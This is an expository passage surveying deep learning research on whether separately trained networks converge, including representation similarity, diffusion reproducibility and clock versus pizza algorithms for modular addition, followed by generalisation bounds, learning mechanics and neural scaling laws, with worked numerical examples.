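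Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, and comparing more pairs raises the best score expected by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. Let c be the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. A real score s then becomes

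(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances or on the overall arrangement.

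*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each network and counts the links the two networks share. In the example with six inputs, both networks link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car, car to bus and bus to train, so the two networks that scored 0.75 before get a perfect score of 1. With real vision and language models, the trend remained after the correction on this global measure too, but it faded as the distances were required to match more closely. So the overall arrangement does converge to some extent, but only when the comparison is limited to which inputs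 are linked.

The number of inputs matters even more. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept k at 10 and enlarged the set of possible neighbours. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small set, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles. In a huge set, the vision model's nearest neighbours are cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Having more inputs does not fully explain the fall, because overlaps between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. When k was always 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently.

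The original scores can be compared with those in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), which reports a best overlap on the Wikipedia pictures of 0.143 between a vision model and a language model, and 0.538 between two vision models. The paper also partly settles a disagreement about whether newer language models still grow more similar to vision models as they get better at reasoning tests. Koepke and colleagues had found that they do not, but the trend returned with detailed captions written by people, with a correlation of 0.66 between similarity and scores on a general-knowledge test. Similarity did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematical word problems, which makes sense if what the models share concerns what things in the world are like.

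All these results are about similar activity, which need not have similar effects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides better evidence than an overlap score because it tests effects more directly. For each word, the researchers found the direction of internal activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation. The researchers then took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the internal activity for part of an image in a model that handles both text and images. The second model then named a different object in that part of the image.

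### Image generators that draw the same picture

Some image generators match far more closely. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same starting noise to seven diffusion models trained on the same collection of small photographs. The models differed in architecture and training procedure but produced nearly the same pictures. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the starting noises led to pictures that a copy-detection program rated as closely matching. GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of generator, did not show this similarity.

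The mathematics of the task explains much of this. At each step, the model estimates the clean picture behind a noisy one. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the possible clean pictures, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy one. Suppose a "picture" is a single number, either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For a noisy value x, the best estimate is tanh(x), which is about 0.46 when x is 0.5. Any network that minimises its error must give this estimate, whatever its weights. If two models make the same estimates and add no randomness of their own, they turn the same noise into the same picture.

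Much of the agreement may need even less than this. According to *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026), the data's Gaussian statistics (the average picture and how pairs of pixels vary together) capture much of the consistency between models trained on different parts of a dataset.

The models share a rule for turning noise into pictures, rather than a preference for particular pictures. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) examines a version of the process that adds fresh noise at every step. When two models received the same sequence of added noise, their pictures became almost identical, even from different starting noise, but with different sequences the similarity stayed around zero.

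Zhang and colleagues also found that the agreement depends on the data. Models trained on few photographs agreed because they had memorised the same ones, while models trained on many more agreed on new pictures. But when the group used the models to fill in missing parts of a picture, those with different types of architecture agreed much less. One reason they suggest is that this procedure gives the networks inputs unlike those in training. If so, the data determine the networks' output only within the range the data cover, as the direct-fit view would predict.

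### Adding with waves

Networks can give the same outputs by different methods, as the two skull networks did. To compare methods, researchers need a task they can decode completely. The standard choice is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later learned to answer the others.

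The network encodes each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The network then combines the waves for a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

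cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

and picks the c with the highest score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since p is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, and so only for the right answer.

For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2. The scores with two frequencies are:

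| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but adding them widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters a great deal for p = 113, because with k = 1 alone an answer off by one scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

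Sums of these five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

They then trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. They also varied the prime, the amount of training data and the number of layers. Every network that learned to generalise while training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, used some version of the algorithm.

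It makes sense that the frequencies vary, because nothing in the task favours one of the 56 frequencies over another. The network starts without any information about which number is which. Renaming every number by multiplying it by 14 and taking the remainder modulo 113 leaves addition unchanged, but turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 14. A perfect theory could predict the algorithm but not the frequencies, unless it also took into account the random starting weights and the choice of training pairs.

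### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that the algorithm itself can vary too. They called the method above the clock and discovered another, the pizza, in similar networks. Both place the numbers on a circle. The clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying waves together. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, and its scores are approximately

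|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and makes the pizza unreliable for some pairs. On a clock face with 12 hours, the first factor is 0.97 for 2 and 3, but only 0.26 for 2 and 7. It is zero for 2 and 8, which lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so it can't be used to distinguish 2 + 8 from 1 + 7. The networks compensate for this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

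A pizza network needs only absolute values, which relu units compute easily, as they did in the comparing network for XOR. A clock network can multiply using attention, the part of a transformer that uses the inputs to set how strongly each one counts. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that gradually turned attention off. Networks with strong attention mostly became clocks, and those with weak attention mostly became pizzas. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. A slight change in design can therefore change the algorithm a network learns for the same task.

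Many networks used neither the clock nor the pizza method. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed Zhong and colleagues' test for arranging the numbers in circles, as did about 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may have used slightly distorted circles. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

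### Looking for a common algorithm

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a more general description. They trained networks to combine operations such as shuffles of five cards, of which there are 120. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to name the single shuffle c with the same effect as doing both. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix M, a table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. The networks learned such matrices and scored each answer by

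trace( M(a)·M(b)·M(c)⁻¹ )

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For the right c, the product is the matrix that changes nothing, which has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is a special case. Its matrices are rotations, and the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos(θ), which gives the cosine score again.

Each set of operations has several basic families of matrices, and networks differed in which families they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks follow the same underlying principles, from strong universality, in which they also have the same features and circuits. They found compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Renaming card shuffles does not turn one family of matrices into another, so the variation in families learned for shuffles is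 harder to explain than the choice of frequencies in modular addition.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. The neurons do something similar with sets of evenly spaced numbers. In a pizza network with p = 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that fires strongly for one number also fires for the numbers 4 above and below it, because 59/15 is about 3.93. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows down the answer, and several groups together identify it.

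The remainder description covers more networks because it leaves out how they combine a and b. An even more abstract description risks being trivial, since all these networks "do modular addition". The remainder description still excludes something, because a network that had memorised a list of answers wouldn't be expected to contain evenly spaced groups. But researchers can't use it to predict which pairs a single circle will get wrong, as they can with the distinction between clocks and pizzas.

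The same waves appear in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model that did modular addition with pictures learned periodic features and combined them using the same trigonometric identities.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on modular multiplication also uses addition on a circle. Earlier studies had found that networks used nearly all frequencies for this task, which suggested a messier algorithm. The paper attributes the many frequencies to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. For p = 7, the powers of 3 leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so these numbers can go around a circle in that order, at positions 0 to 5. Multiplying 6 by 2 then means adding their positions, 3 and 2, to get position 5. The number there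 is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers analysed the trained network with the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies remained.

### Data, training or measurement

Training data seem to determine what a successful network computes, at least for inputs like those in training, much more firmly than how it computes it. Diffusion models with different architectures produced the same pictures when trained on the same data. The clock and pizza networks for modular addition also learned from the same data and gave the same correct answers, but their internal computations differed when their designs did. The vision and language models fit this pattern, since photographs and captions come from a world in which cars have more in common with buses than with horses.

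If structure in the data explains most of the agreement, people looking for principles of networks may end up studying datasets, and some theorists do call for a theory of data. The principles could still be useful, because someone who knew the relevant statistics of a dataset could predict a good deal about any network that learned it well. But this agreement would not be evidence against direct fit, because two networks that merely interpolate between the same examples would also agree.

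When several solutions fit the training data, the training process has to explain which one a network learns. In modular addition, a list of memorised answers, the clock algorithm and the pizza algorithm all fit the training pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, the network memorised the pairs and never generalised. Zhong and colleagues plotted networks by attention strength and width, and found an almost straight boundary between those that learned the clock and those that learned the pizza. This result is closer to a principle of networks, because it connects designers' choices to the algorithm that a network learns. However, the evidence comes from one kind of arithmetic in tiny networks, and nobody has a comparable chart for a language model.

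If two networks agree only because of the measure used to compare them, there is no principle to find, and this was largely the case for the CKA trend. But a poor measure can also hide real agreement, as it did for modular multiplication, so a low score is weak evidence that two networks work differently. Shuffling captions can reveal false agreement, but there is no similar routine check for false disagreement, because someone first has to guess the right way to look at the network.

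## Mathematical theories of learning

A theory of training should explain when a network learns something that works for new examples instead of just memorising the old ones. Statisticians have studied such questions since the 1970s, but their theory failed when researchers applied it to deep networks. Critics cite this failure as a reason to expect no theory at all. A newer group of theorists has largely stopped looking for guarantees and instead tries to calculate what happens during training, much as physicists calculate the motion of a pendulum.

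### When a good score is only luck

If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin flips, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. That person is no better than anyone else at guessing the eleventh. In the same way, if a network can compute a huge number of different functions, training may produce one that fits the training examples by luck.

A generalisation bound is a limit on this luck. Before seeing the n training examples, someone gives each function the network could compute a share P, so that all the shares add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

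true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

for all the functions at once. The true error is the fraction of mistakes a function would make on new examples from the same source.

The simplest choice is to give every function the same share. For 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.022, so with 95% probability a function with no training errors will get at most 2.2% of new examples wrong. But a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^52,800,000 possible settings. With 50,000 examples, the square root is about 19, which makes the bound useless because an error rate of 1,900% is impossible.

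Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that training might reach only a small subset of the functions a network could compute in principle. If that subset were small enough, the classical theory's bound would be useful again.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the set of functions training can reach is not small. They gave every training image a random label, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained standard networks in the usual way. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.20% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories, networks learned practically all of them.

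| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case. Random guessing gives 10% on new images.

The classical bound depends on the set of functions and the number of examples, which are the same for random and real labels. With random labels, Inception makes no training errors but gets 90% of new images wrong, so the square root in the bound must be at least 0.9. It must therefore be at least 0.9 for real labels too, although Inception then gets only 14% of new images wrong. No bound of this kind can do better, whatever measure of the set of functions it uses. The number of weights doesn't predict the error on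 new images either, since the largest of the three networks does worst on real labels.

The researchers trained these networks without regularisation, the usual measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Adding two such measures raised Inception's accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they are not the main reason it generalises. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 this is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

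Ten years later, LawrenceC wrote in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that the result arguably killed the classical theory, while admitting that no single paper kills a field. The result did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained network, and several theorists proposed bounds based on the size of the trained weights, which tend to be smaller when the network is trained on real labels than on random ones.

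LawrenceC's *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested these bounds in 2019. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits. As they added training examples, the networks made fewer errors on new digits, but the bounds went up.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to tell apart points on two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network did well on new points. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere, and the network got all of them wrong. The boundary it had learned bulged around each training point far enough to take in both spheres, but for a new point the bulges averaged out. A uniform bound has to cover every function on nearly every possible set of examples, so it has to allow for sets like the one with the moved points. This makes it useless for a network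 that generalises well.

### Bounds based on compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Theorists have known for decades that the formula above allows unequal shares. Wilson gives larger shares to functions with short descriptions, so a function that takes C bits to store gets a share of roughly 2^(−C).

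Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images and can be compressed to 2,000 bits. Its true error is then at most about 12%, again with 95% probability. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed that far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits, or 3.3 bits each. The square root is then above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. The compression bound therefore separates real labels from random ones, which the classical bound could not do. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%.

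Wilson also argues that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. For example, a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power can fit pure noise perfectly, but it fits a straight line to points that lie on a line, because higher powers are penalised more heavily. Double descent, in which the error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows, is not peculiar to neural networks either. Physicists had described it by 1989, and it also occurs in linear models.

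Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with explanations based on the simplicity of a single function. They know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to success on new examples, and they point out that a function's simplicity depends on how it is described. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, yet there are sets of points of any size for which every possible labelling is matched by some value of α.

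Wilson's bound holds for any shares fixed in advance, even large shares for a few absurdly complicated functions. Short descriptions are a good choice because training on real data tends to find networks that have one. The bound does not explain why training does this, so it is not the missing theorem. Wilson thinks that both neural networks and natural data favour simplicity. After training, larger networks often compress to a smaller size than smaller ones do, and Wilson calls the reason an open question.

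An experiment that Wilson cites suggests that gradient descent is not the main reason neural networks perform well on new examples. Researchers drew random weights repeatedly until they found a network with a low training error. Networks found this way were competitive with trained ones on new examples. This fits the assumption of Valle Pérez and colleagues that performance on new examples depends mostly on how many weight settings produce each function.

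I think Wilson is right that good performance after a perfect fit doesn't contradict any theorem. But a researcher can calculate the compression bound only after training the network, counting its errors and measuring the compressed file. The bound gives a guarantee for a finished network but doesn't predict which architecture will do well on which data, so it can't explain in advance why Inception beats the plain network by 33 points.

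### A mechanics of learning

In a paper from April 2026, revised in November, Simon and colleagues agree that networks favour simple functions. For them the open question is how training produces this preference. They want a theory that starts from the actual rules of training and makes numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should cover the training process, the internal activity and the final weights together, and be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and have clearly stated limits.

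Simon and colleagues are optimistic because they know from the start the rule that changes a network's weights, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations. Training is still complex, so they predict averages, such as the error over many examples. Learning mechanics also describes typical networks rather than the worst case that the classical bounds had to cover.

They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and others become simple when they are infinitely large. Some measured quantities follow simple laws, as in scaling laws and the "edge of stability". Theorists can work out how some training settings should change with a network's size. Finally, separately trained networks resemble each other in the ways already described. The work on solvable networks, infinitely large networks and training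 settings is the most mathematical.

### A network that theorists can solve

Taking the nonlinear function g out of a network leaves a linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs and so can't learn XOR. Its training is still complicated because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

The smallest two-layer example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so it computes w₂w₁x. Suppose the task is to multiply the input by s. Let a stand for the product w₁w₂, which training should bring to s. With the loss (s − a)²/2 and very small steps, gradient descent gives

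dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)/τ

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the time scale and depends on the learning rate. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the square of each is a. The product therefore changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. If a starts at a₀, it reaches half its final size after

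t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Starting from a₀ = 0.01, this takes about 0.75τ if s is 4 and about 2.3τ if s is 1. When the stronger one is half learned, the weaker one has reached only about 4% of its final size.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger linear networks can split into independent components that each follow this equation. A component links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s depends on the data. The result requires inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and starting weights that line up with the task.

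Suppose a network with two inputs has to learn

y₁ = 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

y₂ = 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂

This task has a component of strength 4 for what the two inputs have in common and one of strength 1 for the difference between them. At t = 1.2τ, the network has learned nearly all of the first and a tenth of the second. Its four coefficients are then 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 2.0, so it treats the two inputs almost alike. By t = 4τ, the coefficients are close to their correct values.

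The second layer causes this order. With a single layer, the equation would be da/dt = (s − a)/τ, and both components would reach half their size after about 0.69τ. The timing also depends on the starting weights. If a₀ is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the two components reach half their size after about 1.3τ and 4.6τ, so the second comes much later than the first.

Nobody programmed the network to learn the common pattern first, so this is a general principle in the sense used here, although it holds exactly only for linear networks. The order carries over to some extent to networks with relu units, though the timings do not, since nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. Simon and colleagues report that small starting weights and greater depth strengthen the tendency to learn some components of a task before others. Some theorists suspect that this helps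 networks generalise, because strong patterns in a dataset are more likely to be real and weak ones to be noise.

Theorists have also solved a few networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but each solution covers a special case. The first open problem that Simon and colleagues list for the field is to find a general model of this kind.

### Networks of infinite width

A network often becomes easier to analyse as its layers get wider, for the same reason that a gas is easier to describe than fifty molecules. But it can approach either of two mathematical limits, depending on how its designers scale the output.

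Suppose n hidden units feed one output, and the designers multiply the sum by 1/√n. If training changes each unit's contribution by d in the helpful direction, the output changes by n·d/√n, or √n·d. In a layer of 10,000 units, a change of 0.01 in each moves the output by 1. As n grows, the change needed in each unit approaches zero, so the units keep detecting what they detected at their random start. Theorists call this the lazy limit.

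If the designers multiply by 1/n instead, the output changes only by d. Each unit then has to change by 1 to move the output by 1, however wide the layer is. The units learn new features, and theorists call this the rich limit.

The difference also shows in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the weights of the 200 units grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. With a multiplier 300 times as large, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. A researcher would find the structure of the task inside the first network but mostly random weights inside the second.

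Theorists understand lazy networks very well. A lazy network computes its output by comparing a new input with its training examples, using a measure of similarity that stays fixed during training. Theorists can calculate this measure, the neural tangent kernel, from the architecture and use it to accurately predict the network's error on new examples. The lazy limit is close to an exact version of the direct-fit view.

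Ordinary networks often need fewer examples than the lazy theory predicts, because they also learn which inputs to treat as similar. Wilson gives the example of estimating how far a face in a photograph is turned. Photographs of two people turned by the same angle may have very different pixels. A network that has learned to treat them as similar can estimate an angle of 60 degrees after training only on angles far from 60, whereas comparing raw pixels would require examples close to 60. So a theory of direct fit that leaves out this feature learning can't fully explain why neural networks are effective.

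Many theorists suspect that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that engineers could not obtain in any other way. Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

### From small models to large ones

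The rich limit has led to the clearest engineering use of the theory. Before training a large model, engineers must choose a learning rate. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. Trying many values on a model that costs millions to train is too expensive, so engineers want to find the best value on a small model and reuse it.

With the usual settings this doesn't work, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. For a unit with 256 inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.0004, one step changes the unit's sum by about 0.1 if all the changes push in the same direction. With 8,192 inputs, the same learning rate changes it by about 3.3, which could easily wreck what the network has learned. Dividing the learning rate by 32, the ratio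 of the widths, brings the change back to 0.1.

Greg Yang and colleagues developed µP (maximal update parameterization), a method that specifies how the starting weights and learning rates in each layer of a whole network should change with width. In a 2022 experiment with transformers of various widths, the best learning rate dropped as width increased under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under µP. Engineers can therefore tune a narrow model, which takes less computation, and transfer the result to a wide one.

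This is a general principle by a fairly strict standard, because researchers use it to predict something about a network before training it. The theory does not yet fully explain why transfer works. The calculations assume infinite width, but real models have widths much smaller than the size of their datasets. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles quickly as width grows. Recent experiments suggest that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and roughly determine the best rate, which would partly explain the success of transfer.

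Theory also helps engineers adjust the learning rate when they change the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. If the first step hardly affects the second gradient, two steps with learning rate η, on examples with gradients g₁ and g₂, change the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂). One step with the average gradient and a learning rate of 2η makes the same change. So engineers who double the batch size can double the learning rate and take half as many steps. For Adam and similar methods, theorists argue that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

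### The dispute over usefulness

Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning began working well only recently, so theorists now have many more regularities to explain and can check their ideas quickly. They add that the field has grown and that other sciences took decades to mature.

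A harder objection is that linear networks and infinitely wide layers differ greatly from a large language model. Simon and colleagues concede that extending the theory to such models will be slow. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" of parts of the learning process, such as µP. They also expect theory to help interpretability researchers by showing when their assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a network encodes a feature as a direction in its activity.

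LawrenceC reviewed their paper in *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the Alignment Forum in April 2026, and found a stronger case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. According to LawrenceC, theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain regularities that experimenters had already found. LawrenceC accepts µP as the main exception, but adds that people could have found such rules by trial and error or from toy models. According to the review, the deep learning engineers LawrenceC had spoken to did not find the academic theory useful for language models.

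LawrenceC also thinks the theorists have lowered their ambitions. Learning mechanics is not meant to reveal the algorithm inside any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. This criticism is fair if the aim is to find out where a given model will fail. It is a weaker objection to the claim that general principles exist, since the gas laws are general principles even though they can't locate a particular molecule.

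Another objection is that researchers need a theory of data instead. A commenter on the review argued that the important complexity is probably in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so little success with the best language models. LawrenceC replied that the learner must matter too, because a rock does not generalise from any amount of data, and also questioned whether an adequate explanation has to exist in either the data or the learner. Simon and colleagues think that a theory of learning and a theory of data are both necessary. The linear network supports their view, at least on a small scale. The data determine the strengths 4 and 1, but researchers need the equation for training to show that the network learns one long before the other.

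Some people also ask why researchers should work on a theory that AI systems may soon find on their own. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful and that they expect breakthroughs to come from experts working with AI. LawrenceC considers this their weakest reply, partly because of doubts about how useful the current work is. The need for oversight is a better argument, because people who want to check AI systems themselves need a theory they can understand, whether humans or AI discover it.

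Within days of the review, LawrenceC became slightly more positive after reading more of the work on wide networks. LawrenceC realised that µP grew out of earlier calculations of how signals pass through randomly initialised networks, and was not one researcher's isolated achievement. This meant that at least one tradition had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that worked in practice. LawrenceC still considers the results of 2016 and 2019 damning for the older bounds, and thinks a theory that explains which features a network learns is far from established.

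## Measured laws of training and scale

Experimenters found many of the regularities that theorists are now trying to explain. Two have been especially influential, and neither was designed into the networks. Scaling laws relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data, and the edge of stability relates the curvature of the loss to the learning rate.

### How error falls with size and data

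The best-known scaling law for language models is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average of −ln p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink. Researchers fit all five constants to measured losses.

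Suppose α is 0.34, E is 1.7, the size term A/N^α is 0.10 and the data term is 0.15, so the loss is 1.95. Doubling the number of weights, N, multiplies the size term by 2^(−0.34), or about 0.79. That 21% cut in the size term lowers the total loss by only about 1%, to 1.93. Halving the size term would take about 7.7 times as many weights.

Joel Hestness and colleagues reported power laws of this kind in 2017. According to the online notes *Neural Scaling Laws*, their exponents ranged from 0.07 for language models that predict words to 0.35 for image classification. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not change its exponent. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models followed power laws in model size, training data and computation over many orders of magnitude.

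In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) used such measurements to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between weights and data. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 operations. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23. With nearly the same computation, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

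Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* reports that its own estimates of the formula's constants fit the policy used to train Chinchilla, about 20 tokens per weight, but that the constants in the original paper do not. Kaplan's group had also reached a different conclusion from the Chinchilla paper about the best balance of weights and data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced this disagreement by changing whether they counted the weights in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

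### How far to trust a fitted curve

Small choices in fitting can change the exponent greatly. Suppose the true loss is 1 + 1/D^0.5, with D in millions of tokens. It is 2 at one million tokens and 1.1 at a hundred million. Fitting a pure power law to these two points, without the constant E = 1, would give an exponent of 0.13 instead of 0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out E can easily make an exponent less than half its proper size. They also found that the formula with both N and D often fits much worse than separate curves for each, and that it has little theoretical support.

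*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of fits with too little freedom. Barkeshli's group provides some evidence against this. In their comparison with exponential curves, power laws had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller for the effect of data, and usually at least 5 times smaller for the effect of model size. But power laws could fit better than exponentials and still be the wrong form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the more useful test of fitting the curve to small runs and checking it against a larger one.

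Power laws are also not unique to neural networks. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers fitted them to the learning curves of older methods long before the work on neural scaling laws. Some need little explanation because they follow from simple counting. If someone estimates a coin's chance of heads, p, from the fraction of heads in D flips, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/D, which is a power law in D with an exponent of 1.

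### Where the exponents come from

Neural scaling laws can appear even when the training data contain no power laws. Barkeshli's group trained small transformers to predict the next step of a walker moving at random through a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The loss still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data. The experiment tested a popular explanation for scaling laws, which is that they come from power laws already in the data. In ordinary text, for example, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank.

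The average exponent was 1.03 for size and 0.75 for data. The transformers' loss fell more slowly with extra data than it would with simple counting, which would give a data exponent of 1 on this task.

The group then trained two-layer transformers on real text and on increasingly simple imitations of it, ending with text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The kind of data therefore affects how loss scales, but a power law in the loss does not prove that the data follow one.

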